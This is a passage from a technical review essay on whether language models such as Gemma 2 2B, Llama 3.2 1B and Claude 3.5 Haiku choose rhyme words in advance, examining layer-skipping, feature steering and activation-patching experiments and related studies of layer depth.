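Gemma has more layers than Llama, but it also has more parameters and a wider residual stream (2,304 numbers per position against 2,048), so comparing only these two models can't show whether the boundary depends on depth or size. Jacopin adds that they differ in training data, tokenizer and details of their architecture, and calls the depth claim "suggestive rather than causal". The candle-mi notes list some of the architectural differences. Unlike Llama, Gemma 2 normalises the stream at four points in each layer, limits how large its logits can grow, and alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to a recent stretch of it.

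Jacopin names Pythia as the kind of model family that could isolate depth, but says the test must wait because nobody has trained CLTs for such a family. The main question can be tested now, because counting rhymes, reading the logit lens and skipping layers all work without a CLT. A researcher could count rhymes in models of different depth from one family, skip the last layers of each, and see whether anything changes between sixteen layers and seventeen. The models would have to rhyme well enough for a difference to show and be similar in width.

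### The heads that are supposed to sustain the choice

Prolepsis, Jacopin's name for early commitment that no later layer corrects, also requires attention heads that sustain the choice. To find them, Jacopin suppressed Gemma's features for words ending in "-out", injected a feature for "around", and measured each of the 208 heads' attention from the last position to the altered one. The largest change was in L21:H5 (head 5 of layer 21), where the attention weight fell from 0.316 to 0.270. The weight rose by 0.027 in L20:H6 and by 0.014 in L17:H4. Jacopin describes this as a push and pull, in which some heads drop the old rhyme and others pick up the new one.

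These numbers show that the heads respond to the intervention, but testing whether rhyming depends on them would require disabling L21:H5 and counting the rhymes.

It is also doubtful that the heads were transmitting a decision in these runs. In a separate experiment, Jacopin applied the same intervention at one position after another. At the last position, 31, just before the rhyme word, it raised the probability of "around" to 0.457. At every other position the probability stayed near $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and the follow-up confirmed this for the line break. But the attention measurements come from an intervention at position 23, which is the word "about" by a count through the prompt. So the heads shifted their attention in response to a change that, according to the separate experiment, barely changed the output.

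The layers of these heads are also less informative than they seem, because a change to the residual stream can only affect the layers above it. In both runs, the heads that changed most start one layer above the lowest altered feature. In the first Gemma run, that feature was at L16 and the top twenty heads were all in L17–L24. With a larger CLT, it was at L20 and the top ten heads were all in L21–L25.

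Jacopin attributes the smaller effect in the second run to the injected feature, which was at L25 instead of L22. Neither injection can reach L21:H5 in the same pass, because layer 21 has finished by then, so the suppressed features at L16 and L20 must have caused the shifts in that head. Jacopin also reports a small shift in L21:H5, −0.0035, when "around" was injected without any suppression. A feature injected at L22 could not have caused this shift, and Jacopin doesn't explain it.

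In Llama, the five heads that recurred across rhyme prompts lie in L5–L11, on average at 46% of the network's depth. The heads that recur in factual recall lie deeper, at 80% on average, and none of the five rhyme heads is among the top ten for factual recall. Jacopin concludes that prolepsis is a pattern shared across tasks, but that different heads at different depths carry it out for different tasks.

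But four of the five rhyme heads recur in only two prompts, and the interventions on both prompts altered the same L1 feature, which represents the word "for". On a prompt where the injected feature was at L14, the top ten heads were all at L15. The depth of the "planning heads" therefore depends heavily on which features the experimenter altered, and is weak evidence about where Llama itself handles rhyme.

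A similar problem affects the evidence that early layers matter most. Features injected from L16 raised the probability of the target word by a factor of 160,000, compared with 1,300 from L19, 770 from L22 and 610 from L25. Jacopin attributes this to how many layers remain to pass the signal on. But a CLT feature writes to its own layer and every later one, so the experimenter adds a vector at ten layers when starting from L16 and at only one when starting from L25. *Planning or Improvisation?* also reports that the 160,000-fold increase brought the word's probability to only 0.00036.

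### Can later layers reverse the choice?

The suppression table already contains evidence against irrevocability. Gemma rhymed in eight couplets without L24 and L25, and in two with them. If both conditions used the same couplets, the 24-layer network rhymed in at least six where the full network did not. The simplest explanation is that the last two layers often override a rhyme the network would otherwise have produced. Sandmann and colleagues found late layers overriding good moves in a chess network.

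This explanation isn't certain. Jacopin skipped the layers while Gemma wrote the whole line, so the last two layers may have made a rhyme harder to reach by changing the opening words, without ever replacing a rhyme at the final word. Comparing the lens after L23 with the output, both at the final word of the same line, would distinguish the two cases. In either case, the table is an odd basis for the claim that late layers don't affect the choice, because removing late layers quadruples the rhymes.

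Jacopin also tested irrevocability directly. The test uses the "hidden passage" prompt and makes three changes at its last position, all in a single pass:

1. Suppress the "-out" features at L16 and L25.
2. Inject the "around" feature with strength 10 at L22–L25. This counts as the commitment.
3. Inject a feature for "back" at L23–L25 with a strength between 0 and 20. This counts as the attempted correction.

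| Strength of "back" | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" | Lead of "around" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | $8.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.472 | $9.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | 17.7 |
| 10 | 0.486 | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 15.2 |
| 15 | 0.499 | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 12.9 |
| 20 | 0.509 | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10.5 |

We added the last column, which gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. This equals the difference between the two words' logits.

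The attention of L21:H5 changed by +0.023 in every run, whatever the strength of "back". "Back" was injected at L23–L25, which run after layer 21, so it could not affect this head in the same pass. The "around" injection starts at L22, so it could not affect the head either. Only the suppression at L16 could, and its strength never changed. The head would therefore have stayed constant even if "back" had won easily. Jacopin takes the constant value as a sign that the commitment has locked the head in place and that L23–L25 cannot override it, but the result does not support that interpretation.

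The probabilities are more relevant, because "back" could have overtaken "around" and didn't. But the test favored "around", since the experimenter kept injecting it at L23, L24 and L25, the same layers in which "back" was supposed to correct it. A commitment that the network had made by L22 would have had to persist through those layers without repeated injection.

*Planning or Improvisation?* found that both the suppressed and the injected features are inactive at the last position when Gemma runs normally. Suppressing an inactive feature removes nothing and instead adds a vector pointing opposite to the feature's direction. The test therefore set one artificial intervention against another, and left open whether Gemma's later layers can reverse a choice that Gemma itself has made.

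No run injects "back" without "around", so we don't know whether the "back" feature could win at these three layers even unopposed. If it couldn't, its failure against "around" is not evidence about commitment.

The last column suggests that the correction was too weak. Each additional 5 units of strength cut the lead of "around" over "back" by about 2.4, with no sign of levelling off. If the trend continued, the two words would be level at a strength of about 42. That is a long extrapolation from the maximum tested strength of 20, and normalisation or Gemma's limit on logits could change the trend before then. Jacopin went up to 100 in the follow-up's experiments, so stronger runs would be easy to do. Within the tested range, the effects of the two injections seem to add, with no sign that either one has already fixed the choice of word.

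### The same question for facts

Jacopin looked for the same pattern in Llama's factual recall, using 89 pairs of prompts about different subjects. Llama answers both prompts in each pair correctly. Jacopin patched in the residual stream from the other prompt at the tokens that name the subject, four layers at a time.

| Layers patched | Answers changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L3 | 134 of 596 | 22.5% |
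| L4–L7 | 124 of 596 | 20.8% |
| L8–L11 | 105 of 596 | 17.6% |
| L12–L15 | 0 of 596 | 0% |

Across the whole experiment, 48.3% of the changed answers exactly matched the other prompt's answer, so the patch often redirects the model rather than just disrupting its output. Jacopin concludes that the factual decision is irrevocable by layer 12.

The zero is much better supported than the one from the rhyme experiment. Jacopin's confidence interval reaches only 0.6%, but it treats all 596 patches as independent when they come from 89 pairs. Counting each pair once raises the upper limit to about 3%, which is still low.

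However, the model may only finish reading the subject at layer 12, and not the decision. In the Dallas example from the first section, attention has to bring information about "Dallas" to the last position before the model can answer there. Once it has, several cities might still be candidates at the last position, but replacing the stream at "Dallas" would not affect any of them.

Another experiment in the candle-mi documentation supports this. It patched the subject token of "The capital of France is" in Llama, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original prediction came back. Recovery was above 99% up to L8, then fell from 92% at L9 to 72% at L11 and 0% at L15. Recovery at L15 has to be zero because no attention follows the last layer. The decline before L15 is gradual, as expected if the last position collects the information over several layers.

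The head that responds most often to the factual patches, L15:H8, is in the last layer, and it usually attends less to the subject when the subject is wrong. Some reading of the subject therefore seems to continue through the last layer without changing the answer, which fits Jacopin's view better. But Jacopin measured a total attention shift of 0.384 when patching L0–L3 and only 0.063 when patching L12–L15, so little of that late reading depends on what the patch replaced.

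Testing whether the decision is final requires intervening at the last position, against the leading answer. Jacopin did something close to this in another part of the paper. Adding the difference between the streams for France and Germany switched the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin", and according to the paper this worked at any layer. Pushes below about 1.2 times that difference faded within one or two layers, but a large enough push still changed the answer, which is hard to reconcile with an irrevocable decision.

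### An explanation without a commitment circuit

Jacopin suggests that whatever persistence remains may instead come from a strong prediction staying in the running sum without any head maintaining it.

The paper cannot rule this out, but it prefers dedicated circuitry because rhyme and factual recall seem to use different heads at different depths, and because the correction test did not change the commitment. Neither reason is strong, since the depth of the rhyme heads largely follows from the layers of the altered features, and the correction test could not have moved L21:H5 under either explanation. The lead of "around" falls steadily, as one would expect from simple addition.

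If the alternative is right, a network needs only enough layers to give one word a clear lead, and how large that lead must be would depend on how much the remaining layers reduce it. Gemma and Llama could then differ because Llama's last layer reduces a rhyme's lead more, or because Llama's earlier layers build a smaller lead. Ten more layers would not necessarily help with either.

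## What layer skipping shows about language models in general

The rhyme experiment skipped three blocks of layers in one model. Other researchers have skipped layers in dozens of models and on many tasks, and their results help in judging Jacopin's. They also show, as counting rhymes cannot, that the upper half of a language model mostly works on the next word and adds little that later words depend on.

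### The middle layers are the easiest to spare

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running L5 before L4. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. The exception was the first layer, and deleting it was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding.

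Keeping 95% of predictions is less impressive when a model has to write several words in a row. If each word of an eight-word line had an independent 95% chance of staying the same, the whole line would stay the same about 66% of the time. At 72% per word, that falls to about 7%.

Swapping did less damage than deleting, which suggests that some neighbouring layers hardly depend on each other. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran the middle layers of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B in reverse order, in random order, and in parallel. In the parallel run, every middle layer read the same input, and the average of their outputs went on to the upper layers. All three changes did less damage than skipping the same layers. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one did more damage than skipping them, so the layers are not interchangeable.

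The parallel run is relevant to minimum depth because layers that all read the same input can't build on each other's results. Ten middle layers run this way count as one very wide layer, which leaves Llama 2 7B with 23 layers in a row instead of 32. As more layers ran in parallel, scores fell only gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that these problems depend on steps in a fixed order within a single pass. That is plausible, but the model wasn't retrained, so the failure again doesn't establish a minimum depth.

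The effect of skipping layers also depends on whether they are consecutive. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports a test on LLaDA, a model that fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score when no two skipped layers were consecutive and 40% when consecutive layers were allowed. On a set of programming tasks, the figures were 60% and 8%. Jacopin skipped only consecutive layers, which may be an especially harsh test, although LLaDA works too differently from Gemma for us to be sure.

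### Removing up to half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed much larger blocks of layers. For a given block size, they removed the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, then trained the network briefly on ordinary web text to repair the damage. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to chance.

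| Models | Share of layers removed at the drop |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

Even at the lower Llama 2 figure, the 7B model keeps about 18 of its 32 layers. Answering a multiple-choice question requires choosing one of the options, so about 18 layers are enough for this kind of decision. Sixteen may also be enough, since failure after healing doesn't establish a minimum.

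Mathematics was much less robust. In Llama 2 70B, removing any number of layers lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues considered whether the deeper layers might be necessary for reasoning, or whenever a model writes many tokens before it answers. To test this, they had the shortened models write out their reasoning on MMLU before answering. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat over a range of cuts, which favors the reasoning explanation. But the intact model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so there was less accuracy to lose.

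They also tried removing the deepest layers, apart from the last one. After healing, this worked almost as well as choosing the block by similarity. Without healing, accuracy fell quickly to near chance as they removed more layers. This makes it more likely that removing L22–L25 from Gemma without healing did general damage, although Gemma still rhymed without L24 and L25.

### Late layers mostly affect the current token

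These studies measured how well a shortened model performs overall. Csordás and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models to study what each layer contributes to. In the Llama models, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers.

They then measured the effect of skipping each layer on GSM8K prompts. When they skipped a late layer of Llama 3.1 70B at every position, the output probabilities still changed considerably. When they skipped it only up to a random position, the predictions at later positions hardly changed, and neither did what the later layers added there. Skipping a layer in the first half had a strong effect on later positions. The upper half of this 80-layer model therefore matters for predicting the next word, but what it adds has little effect on predictions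 of the words after that.

Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a late layer has few layers after it that can use its output. But L45 has 34 layers after it, so the architecture does not explain a sharp change near the middle.

Taking the maximum over prompts and tokens makes the weak effect of the late layers more convincing, since even the strongest case was weak. It also means that a single unusual token could have produced the strong effect of the early layers, so that effect is less informative. If late layers help later words only in rare situations, such as the end of a rhyming line, a sample of maths problems would probably not show it.

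In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers also have little effect on later positions, but the lower layers differ in that they seem to work on each position almost separately. The model starts combining information across positions only around L40, well past the middle of its 64 layers, and a single layer appears to move most of that information.

Siji and colleagues applied the test to 26 protein models from seven families. In most of them, skipping late layers had little effect on other positions, and in several families this pattern was stronger in larger models. Many of these models aren't trained to predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't be the only cause. The ESM3 family was an exception, with the weakest effects mainly in its earliest layers.

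### Deeper models seem to stretch the same computation

Csordás and colleagues conclude that Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, mostly does the same computation as the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B, spread over more layers in smaller steps. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's internal state from the smaller model's. If deeper models used their extra layers for new kinds of computation, their later states should be hard to predict from those of a shallower model. The best matches were between layers at about the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model.

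This evidence comes from one pair of models, and a linear map can predict most of a vector well but miss a small component that decides between "night" and "light". But Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found something similar across four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They use "effective depth" to mean how far up the network the main computation extends before later layers only refine the result. One of their measures is the layer at which contributions, on average, stop opposing the existing stream and start reinforcing it. The values below are for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag.

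| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | L16 | 61% |
| 7B | 28 | L17 | 64% |
| 14B | 48 | L27 | 58% |
| 32B | 64 | L43 | 69% |

The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers and change at almost the same layer. The two deeper models change much later. So the turning point seems to depend more on the number of layers than on the number of parameters.

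This makes it risky to apply a layer number from one model to another. L22 is 85% of the way up Gemma 2 2B. If Llama 3.2 1B were a compressed version of the same computation, the corresponding layer would be L13 or L14. Even if Gemma settles a rhyme around L22, that would not show that a sixteen-layer network has too few layers to do the same. A computation can't be compressed into arbitrarily few layers, because each layer can do only a limited amount of sequential work. The limit can't be determined from either study, since the shallowest models compared have 28 layers.

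Lad and colleagues included Llama 3.2 1B in a wider comparison of sixteen models. They counted neurons that raise the scores of particular words and neurons that lower them. Neurons that raise scores become more common from around the middle of the network, until neurons that lower scores outnumber them near the end. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a stage of assembling a prediction followed by a stage of sharpening it. A sixteen-layer model therefore appears to have a late stage for narrowing down its next word, though the counts don't measure how well that stage handles rhymes.

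Spreading the same computation over more layers may still be useful. Across 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark performance even after accounting for the widths of the residual stream and the MLPs. Smaller steps might make predictions more accurate without allowing any new kind of computation.

### Which tasks fail first

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time, mainly from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The largest losses were in different places for different tasks:

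| Task | Model | Where removal hurts most | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stored value | Llama 3.1 8B | First few layers | About 80 points |
| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | About 30 points |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 8B | Particular layers, including L6, L23 and L35 | More than 50 points |

Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval and common-sense knowledge depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones, but their results are less clear-cut. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, they emphasize the middle and deep layers in one part of the paper, but in another they describe the shallow and middle layers as critical and the deeper ones as only stabilizing.

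L35 is the last layer of Qwen3 8B, so it can influence later tokens only through the token the model writes. Even so, removing certain single heads in that layer lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call these reasoning heads, but they might only help produce the right next token, such as the correct digit or one that fits the expected answer format. One wrong digit can ruin a long solution, so a model that picks tokens less accurately can seem to have lost reasoning ability.

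How much a layer appears to matter also depends on the scoring method. On MMLU, Song and colleagues first compared the probabilities the model gave the answer options, and found that only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to write out an answer to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers hurt too. Jacopin used the more demanding kind of test, counting rhymes in written lines. Comparing the probabilities of rhyming and non-rhyming words at the end of a fixed line might have shown that Gemma could still rank a rhyme first without L22–L25.

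Other studies also find that performance on mathematics and reasoning drops after only a few layers are removed. In *A Comparative analysis*, skipping two of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 62% to 51%, and skipping four lowered it to 26%. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) removed the layers that changed the residual stream least, and found a clear drop on reasoning tasks but little change on knowledge tasks.

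But removing a layer can also help. *TELL-TALE* (2025) reports that a Llama model did better on a harder version of GSM8K without L3, and that other models improved at mathematics without one to three of their early-to-middle layers. Testing every layer and keeping the best result will produce some gains by chance. Still, these gains make it less surprising that Gemma rhymed more often without L5–L9.

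None of these results separates search from commitment to an answer. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may never have found the right number, or may have found it and then written a different one.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If search takes successive steps, a longer search should need more layers, unless the model writes some of the steps down. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

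$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later positions, and layers are numbered from 1. In a four-layer network, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, while effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3. The score did not rise with difficulty level on MATH, a set of complex maths problems. It also did not rise with the number of factual steps, or hops, that questions required.

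Several features of the test could hide a real increase. It used only 20 random examples per level. It also started from the largest effect in the sample, so an easy problem that needs late layers at one token may get the same score as a hard problem that needs them at fifty. A harder maths problem may also have a longer written solution in which no single token is harder to produce.

The score also measures effects only on later positions, not the current one, so it could not detect late layers working longer on the answer due next.

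Hu and colleagues did measure predictions at the current position, and they also report no consistent increase in effective depth from HellaSwag to GSM8K to AIME, a high-school maths contest. However, their measures disagree. For the 7B instruct model on HellaSwag, the effective depth is L17 by the measure in the table above, but L25 or L26 by two measures based on the logit lens. For one 1.5B reasoning model, a lens measure gives L20 on HellaSwag, L1 on GSM8K and L24 on AIME. They acknowledge this instability. In the three 14B models, the measure from the table is three to five layers higher on both maths tests than on HellaSwag, but no higher on AIME than on GSM8K. This suggests that effective depth depends more on the kind of text than on its difficulty.

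Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. Their stories describe family relations in chains of two to ten hops. For example, if Ann has a son called Ben and Ben has a sister called Cara, then Cara is Ann's daughter. The answer is always a single token and the model writes nothing before it, so the model has to do all the computation in one forward pass.

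In one study that used the logit lens on 100 stories of each length, most of the smaller models began to favor the right answer at the same layer for short and long chains. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long chains. This difference is the best evidence here that pretrained models use more layers for a longer search, but it is modest because the models also get more long chains wrong, which makes it harder to see where their accuracy starts to rise.

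Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and used activation patching to find the layer at which information about that relation left its original position. This layer was generally lower in longer stories. So the pretrained models spread the work over more layers mainly by starting earlier. This is compatible with Csordás and colleagues finding no shift towards later layers.

The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. For longer chains, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Large started combining information earlier and finished later. When the researchers let all the weights change, accuracy on harder stories also rose at later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in their training. The researchers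 suggest that a network that already uses its full depth for ten hops has no layers left for longer chains.

Csordás and colleagues found something similar when they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. The models used more depth for later steps in a calculation, especially when they were not also trained to predict the question, possibly because questions are hard to predict and a model that has to predict them spends layers refining its guesses. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic made little difference, and processing was deeper only at the last one or two tokens before the answer. The from-scratch result is suggestive at most, because it comes from reading plots of just four examples.

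*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that adding layers gradually during training makes models use their depth more effectively. A pretrained model's failure to use its upper half for a longer calculation may therefore come from the way it was trained rather than from a limit of networks that deep.

### When a choice has to be ready

A choice of "night" at the line break can affect the second line only through the layers above the one where the choice forms. If later positions use almost nothing that the upper half of the network adds, the choice must already be in the residual stream by about the middle layer, which would be around L12 in Gemma 2 2B.

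A model can leave the choice of rhyme word until the word is due, and the late layers can still change which word comes out then. Curth and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first for up to half of the ten-hop stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10% after the last layer. The final output was often a blank line to fill in. This may be partly because the prompts lacked the model's expected format, but it shows that a late layer can replace a correct candidate at the position where the answer is due.

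On this account, Jacopin's removal of L22–L25 mainly tested how Gemma chooses the current word. Those layers would be too late to form a plan at the line break for use in the next line. If commitment needs more than sixteen layers, it would need them for choosing the current word, and a choice made in advance would have to fit into fewer layers.

This inference is tentative because none of these measurements of effects on later tokens includes Gemma, and the boundary is not in the middle of every model. In Qwen 3 32B, a choice could form as late as about L39 and still be available to the layer that moves most of the information to later positions.

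Like cosine similarity, the size of a change in the residual stream could be a misleading measure, because a small change could reflect an important choice. Csordás and colleagues also measured output probabilities, which would reveal a small change with a large effect, but only if the sampled text contained a place where the change mattered. Maths solutions rarely depend on a particular word chosen eight words in advance.

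Late layers can also influence later words by changing which word the model writes now. The test doesn't measure this effect because it keeps the text fixed. If L24 changes the choice from "someone" to "dawn", "night" becomes a more natural ending. A late layer can therefore affect the rest of the line without any stored plan.

Applying the same test to couplets would be more direct. An experimenter could skip L13–L25 in Gemma for every token up to and including the line break, then run all layers for the second line. If the rhymes disappeared, the cause could be a lost plan or general damage from skipping thirteen layers in a row, and skipping smaller blocks would help to tell which. If the rhymes survived, the upper half would not be necessary for preparing them in the first line. But they would also survive if Gemma prepared nothing there and only attended to "fright" when producing the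 last word.

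## Where and in which models the rhyme is chosen in advance

To test whether a model picks its rhyme at the line break or only when the rhyme word is due, researchers change the model's state at a single token position and check whether the end of the next line changes. Skipping a layer at every position cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku picks its rhyme at the line break

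Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". CLT features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then suppressed both features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The words before the rhyme could change too. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison.

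Haiku has therefore done much of its search by the line break. It is less clear whether it has also committed to a rhyme, because two candidates are active there and suppressing one leads the model to use the other. The intervention failed at every later position, which suggests that the model had chosen by then, but it may just not store its choice at those positions.

As *Planning or Improvisation?* points out, Lindsey and colleagues don't report the steering strength they used, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. They also found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either the CLT misses some of these features or Haiku doesn't always plan.

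### The same intervention in small open models

Jacopin tried the intervention on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B, with prompts that break off just before the rhyme word. In six of seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, the effect peaked at the final prompt token, and in the other it peaked one token earlier. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature in Gemma and Llama. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, always at the final token. Intervening at the line break, the only position that worked in Haiku, had no effect.

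Most effects in the seven combinations were tiny. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, but never more than 0.009 in the Qwen3 models. The effect also depended heavily on the choice of feature. In one Qwen3 combination, switching to another feature for the same rhyme changed the increase from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

The last position has an advantage in this test because a vector added there goes directly to the output head, while a vector added earlier has to reach the last position through attention. To see how much this matters, Jacopin injected ten random features in each of three combinations. In 25 of the 30 draws, the random feature raised the probability of its own top word at the last position, though never above 0.003. So the location of the peak mostly shows where an added vector has the most influence. Only the size of the effect in Gemma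 and Llama depends much on the particular feature.

This makes the Haiku result more striking, since the position with the most leverage had no effect there. But Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a completed line, while Jacopin's search tends to select features that directly promote a word in the output and may have little to do with planning.

A prompt that stops right before the rhyme word also leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the prompts off at the preceding line break, steered there, and had the models write the whole last line. The models wrote the injected word at once. When it was "around", 703 of Gemma's 720 lines began with it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in the prompt's original rhyme.

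The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. Excluding lines that end in "around", it rose from 17 to 23, which is well within chance. Jacopin also argues that steering removes rhymes of this kind, because 17 unsteered lines without "around" ended in one and no steered line did. However, only 17 of the 720 steered lines lack "around", so few could have counted. By any of these criteria, the effect is far below the 70% in Haiku.

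### Replacing the whole state at the line break

A failed injection may only mean that the experimenter picked the wrong feature. Activation patching avoids this problem because it copies all the model's activations at a position, including any information for which no one has found a feature.

Jacopin took pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin copied Gemma 2 2B's state at the third line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, and the model then wrote the fourth line. It used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying (p = 0.12), and used the original rhyme just as often as it did without the copying. The experiment could have missed a true effect of up to about 1.4%.

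The two states differed measurably. With the patch, the fourth line opened with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without it. Gemma's state at the line break therefore carries information about the preceding word, but Gemma seems to make almost no use of it for the rhyme.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already reached a similar conclusion with sparse features of the MLP outputs. They count a feature as planning if it meets two conditions:

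- It points towards a word that appears later in the output.
- Subtracting it early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later word.

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. Features that pointed to "habit" mattered only at the last position, where they combined with features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab"). This result comes from a single prompt, but it agrees with Jacopin's.

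The same model did meet the conditions in some short programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python code writes as index 1. A feature pointing to "1" was active eleven tokens before the "1" appeared. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early and never specified how to sort. Their conditions are fairly loose, since almost any disturbance that changes how the program continues will also remove the later token. The evidence would be stronger if injecting a "0" feature produced a program that sorts by the first element. Still, the example suggests that 26 layers are enough to make some choices in advance, even if Gemma 2 2B doesn't do so when it rhymes.

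### Does Gemma 2 2B commit early?

Jacopin originally claimed that Gemma 2 2B commits to a rhyme early and that no later layer corrects the choice. "Early" could mean before the model writes the line, or in the lower layers at the position where it has to produce the rhyme word.

The first meaning now has very little support. The steering experiments behind the claim worked only at the last position, and two other methods also found no sign of a rhyme at the line break. The second meaning remains possible because none of these experiments tests it, but the evidence for it was already weak. This is one more reason to read the sixteen-layer hypothesis as a claim about how a model picks the next word.

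Jacopin concludes only that the tests did not recover a plan in Gemma, and withdrew an earlier version's claim to have found improvisation. Gemma may still plan the rhyme. The patching experiment replaced the state at the line break but not at the last word of the third line, so it would miss a rhyme prepared at that word.

### A handoff in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui patched both positions in 14 models from three families. They used five pairs of opening lines that differ in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and sampled 20 completions for each pair. They counted a patch as successful if the second line rhymed with the word from the other run. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line ("and hoped that"), so a patch could not work merely by changing how the line opens, as Jacopin's injections did.

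In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked in the lower layers and stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work around the same layer and peaked at layer 33, where it switched the rhyme in 63% of lines. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff.

The pattern makes sense if the rhyme moves from one position to the other:

1. Up to about layer 28, only the state at "fright" carries the rhyme in a form that the model will use.
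2. In layers 28 and 30, attention heads at the line break copy the rhyme from "fright". A patch to "fright" below these layers changes what they copy.
3. Above layer 30, the positions of the second line get the rhyme from the line break. Changing "fright" is then too late, but changing the line break works.

Five heads do most of the copying, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30. Replacing the outputs of the top three at the line break had almost no effect, while replacing all five switched 46% of lines. Ma and Rui then ran a stricter test in which the heads' outputs changed only because of what they read at the last word. This switched 57% of lines, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the entire state. Patching MLPs in the same way switched no lines.

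The first test used only five pairs of lines, and at layer 33 the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But a second method gave a similar result. Ma and Rui calculated the average difference between the states for two rhymes and added it at the line break in new prompts. With ten rhymes, adding this difference in layers 30–40 switched the rhyme in 85–95% of lines.

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B showed no handoff with either method. Patching the last word still worked in late layers, and patching the line break had almost no effect. Yet in both models, a simple classifier trained on the states at the line break predicted the coming rhyme far better than one trained on the positions that followed. As in Gemma 2 2B, the line break contains information about the rhyme, but the model doesn't rely on it. This is a good reason to distrust claims about planning based only on what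 can be decoded from a model's states.

Even in Gemma 3 27B, the line break may receive only a rhyme sound, not a specific word. The patched line only had to rhyme with "fear", so "near" or "appear" would both have counted. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried to steer between two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light". Steering at the line break changed a word's probability by at most 50 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 20 in Gemma 2 9B, less than when they steered between rhymes. So the handoff seems to narrow the candidates rather than settle on one.

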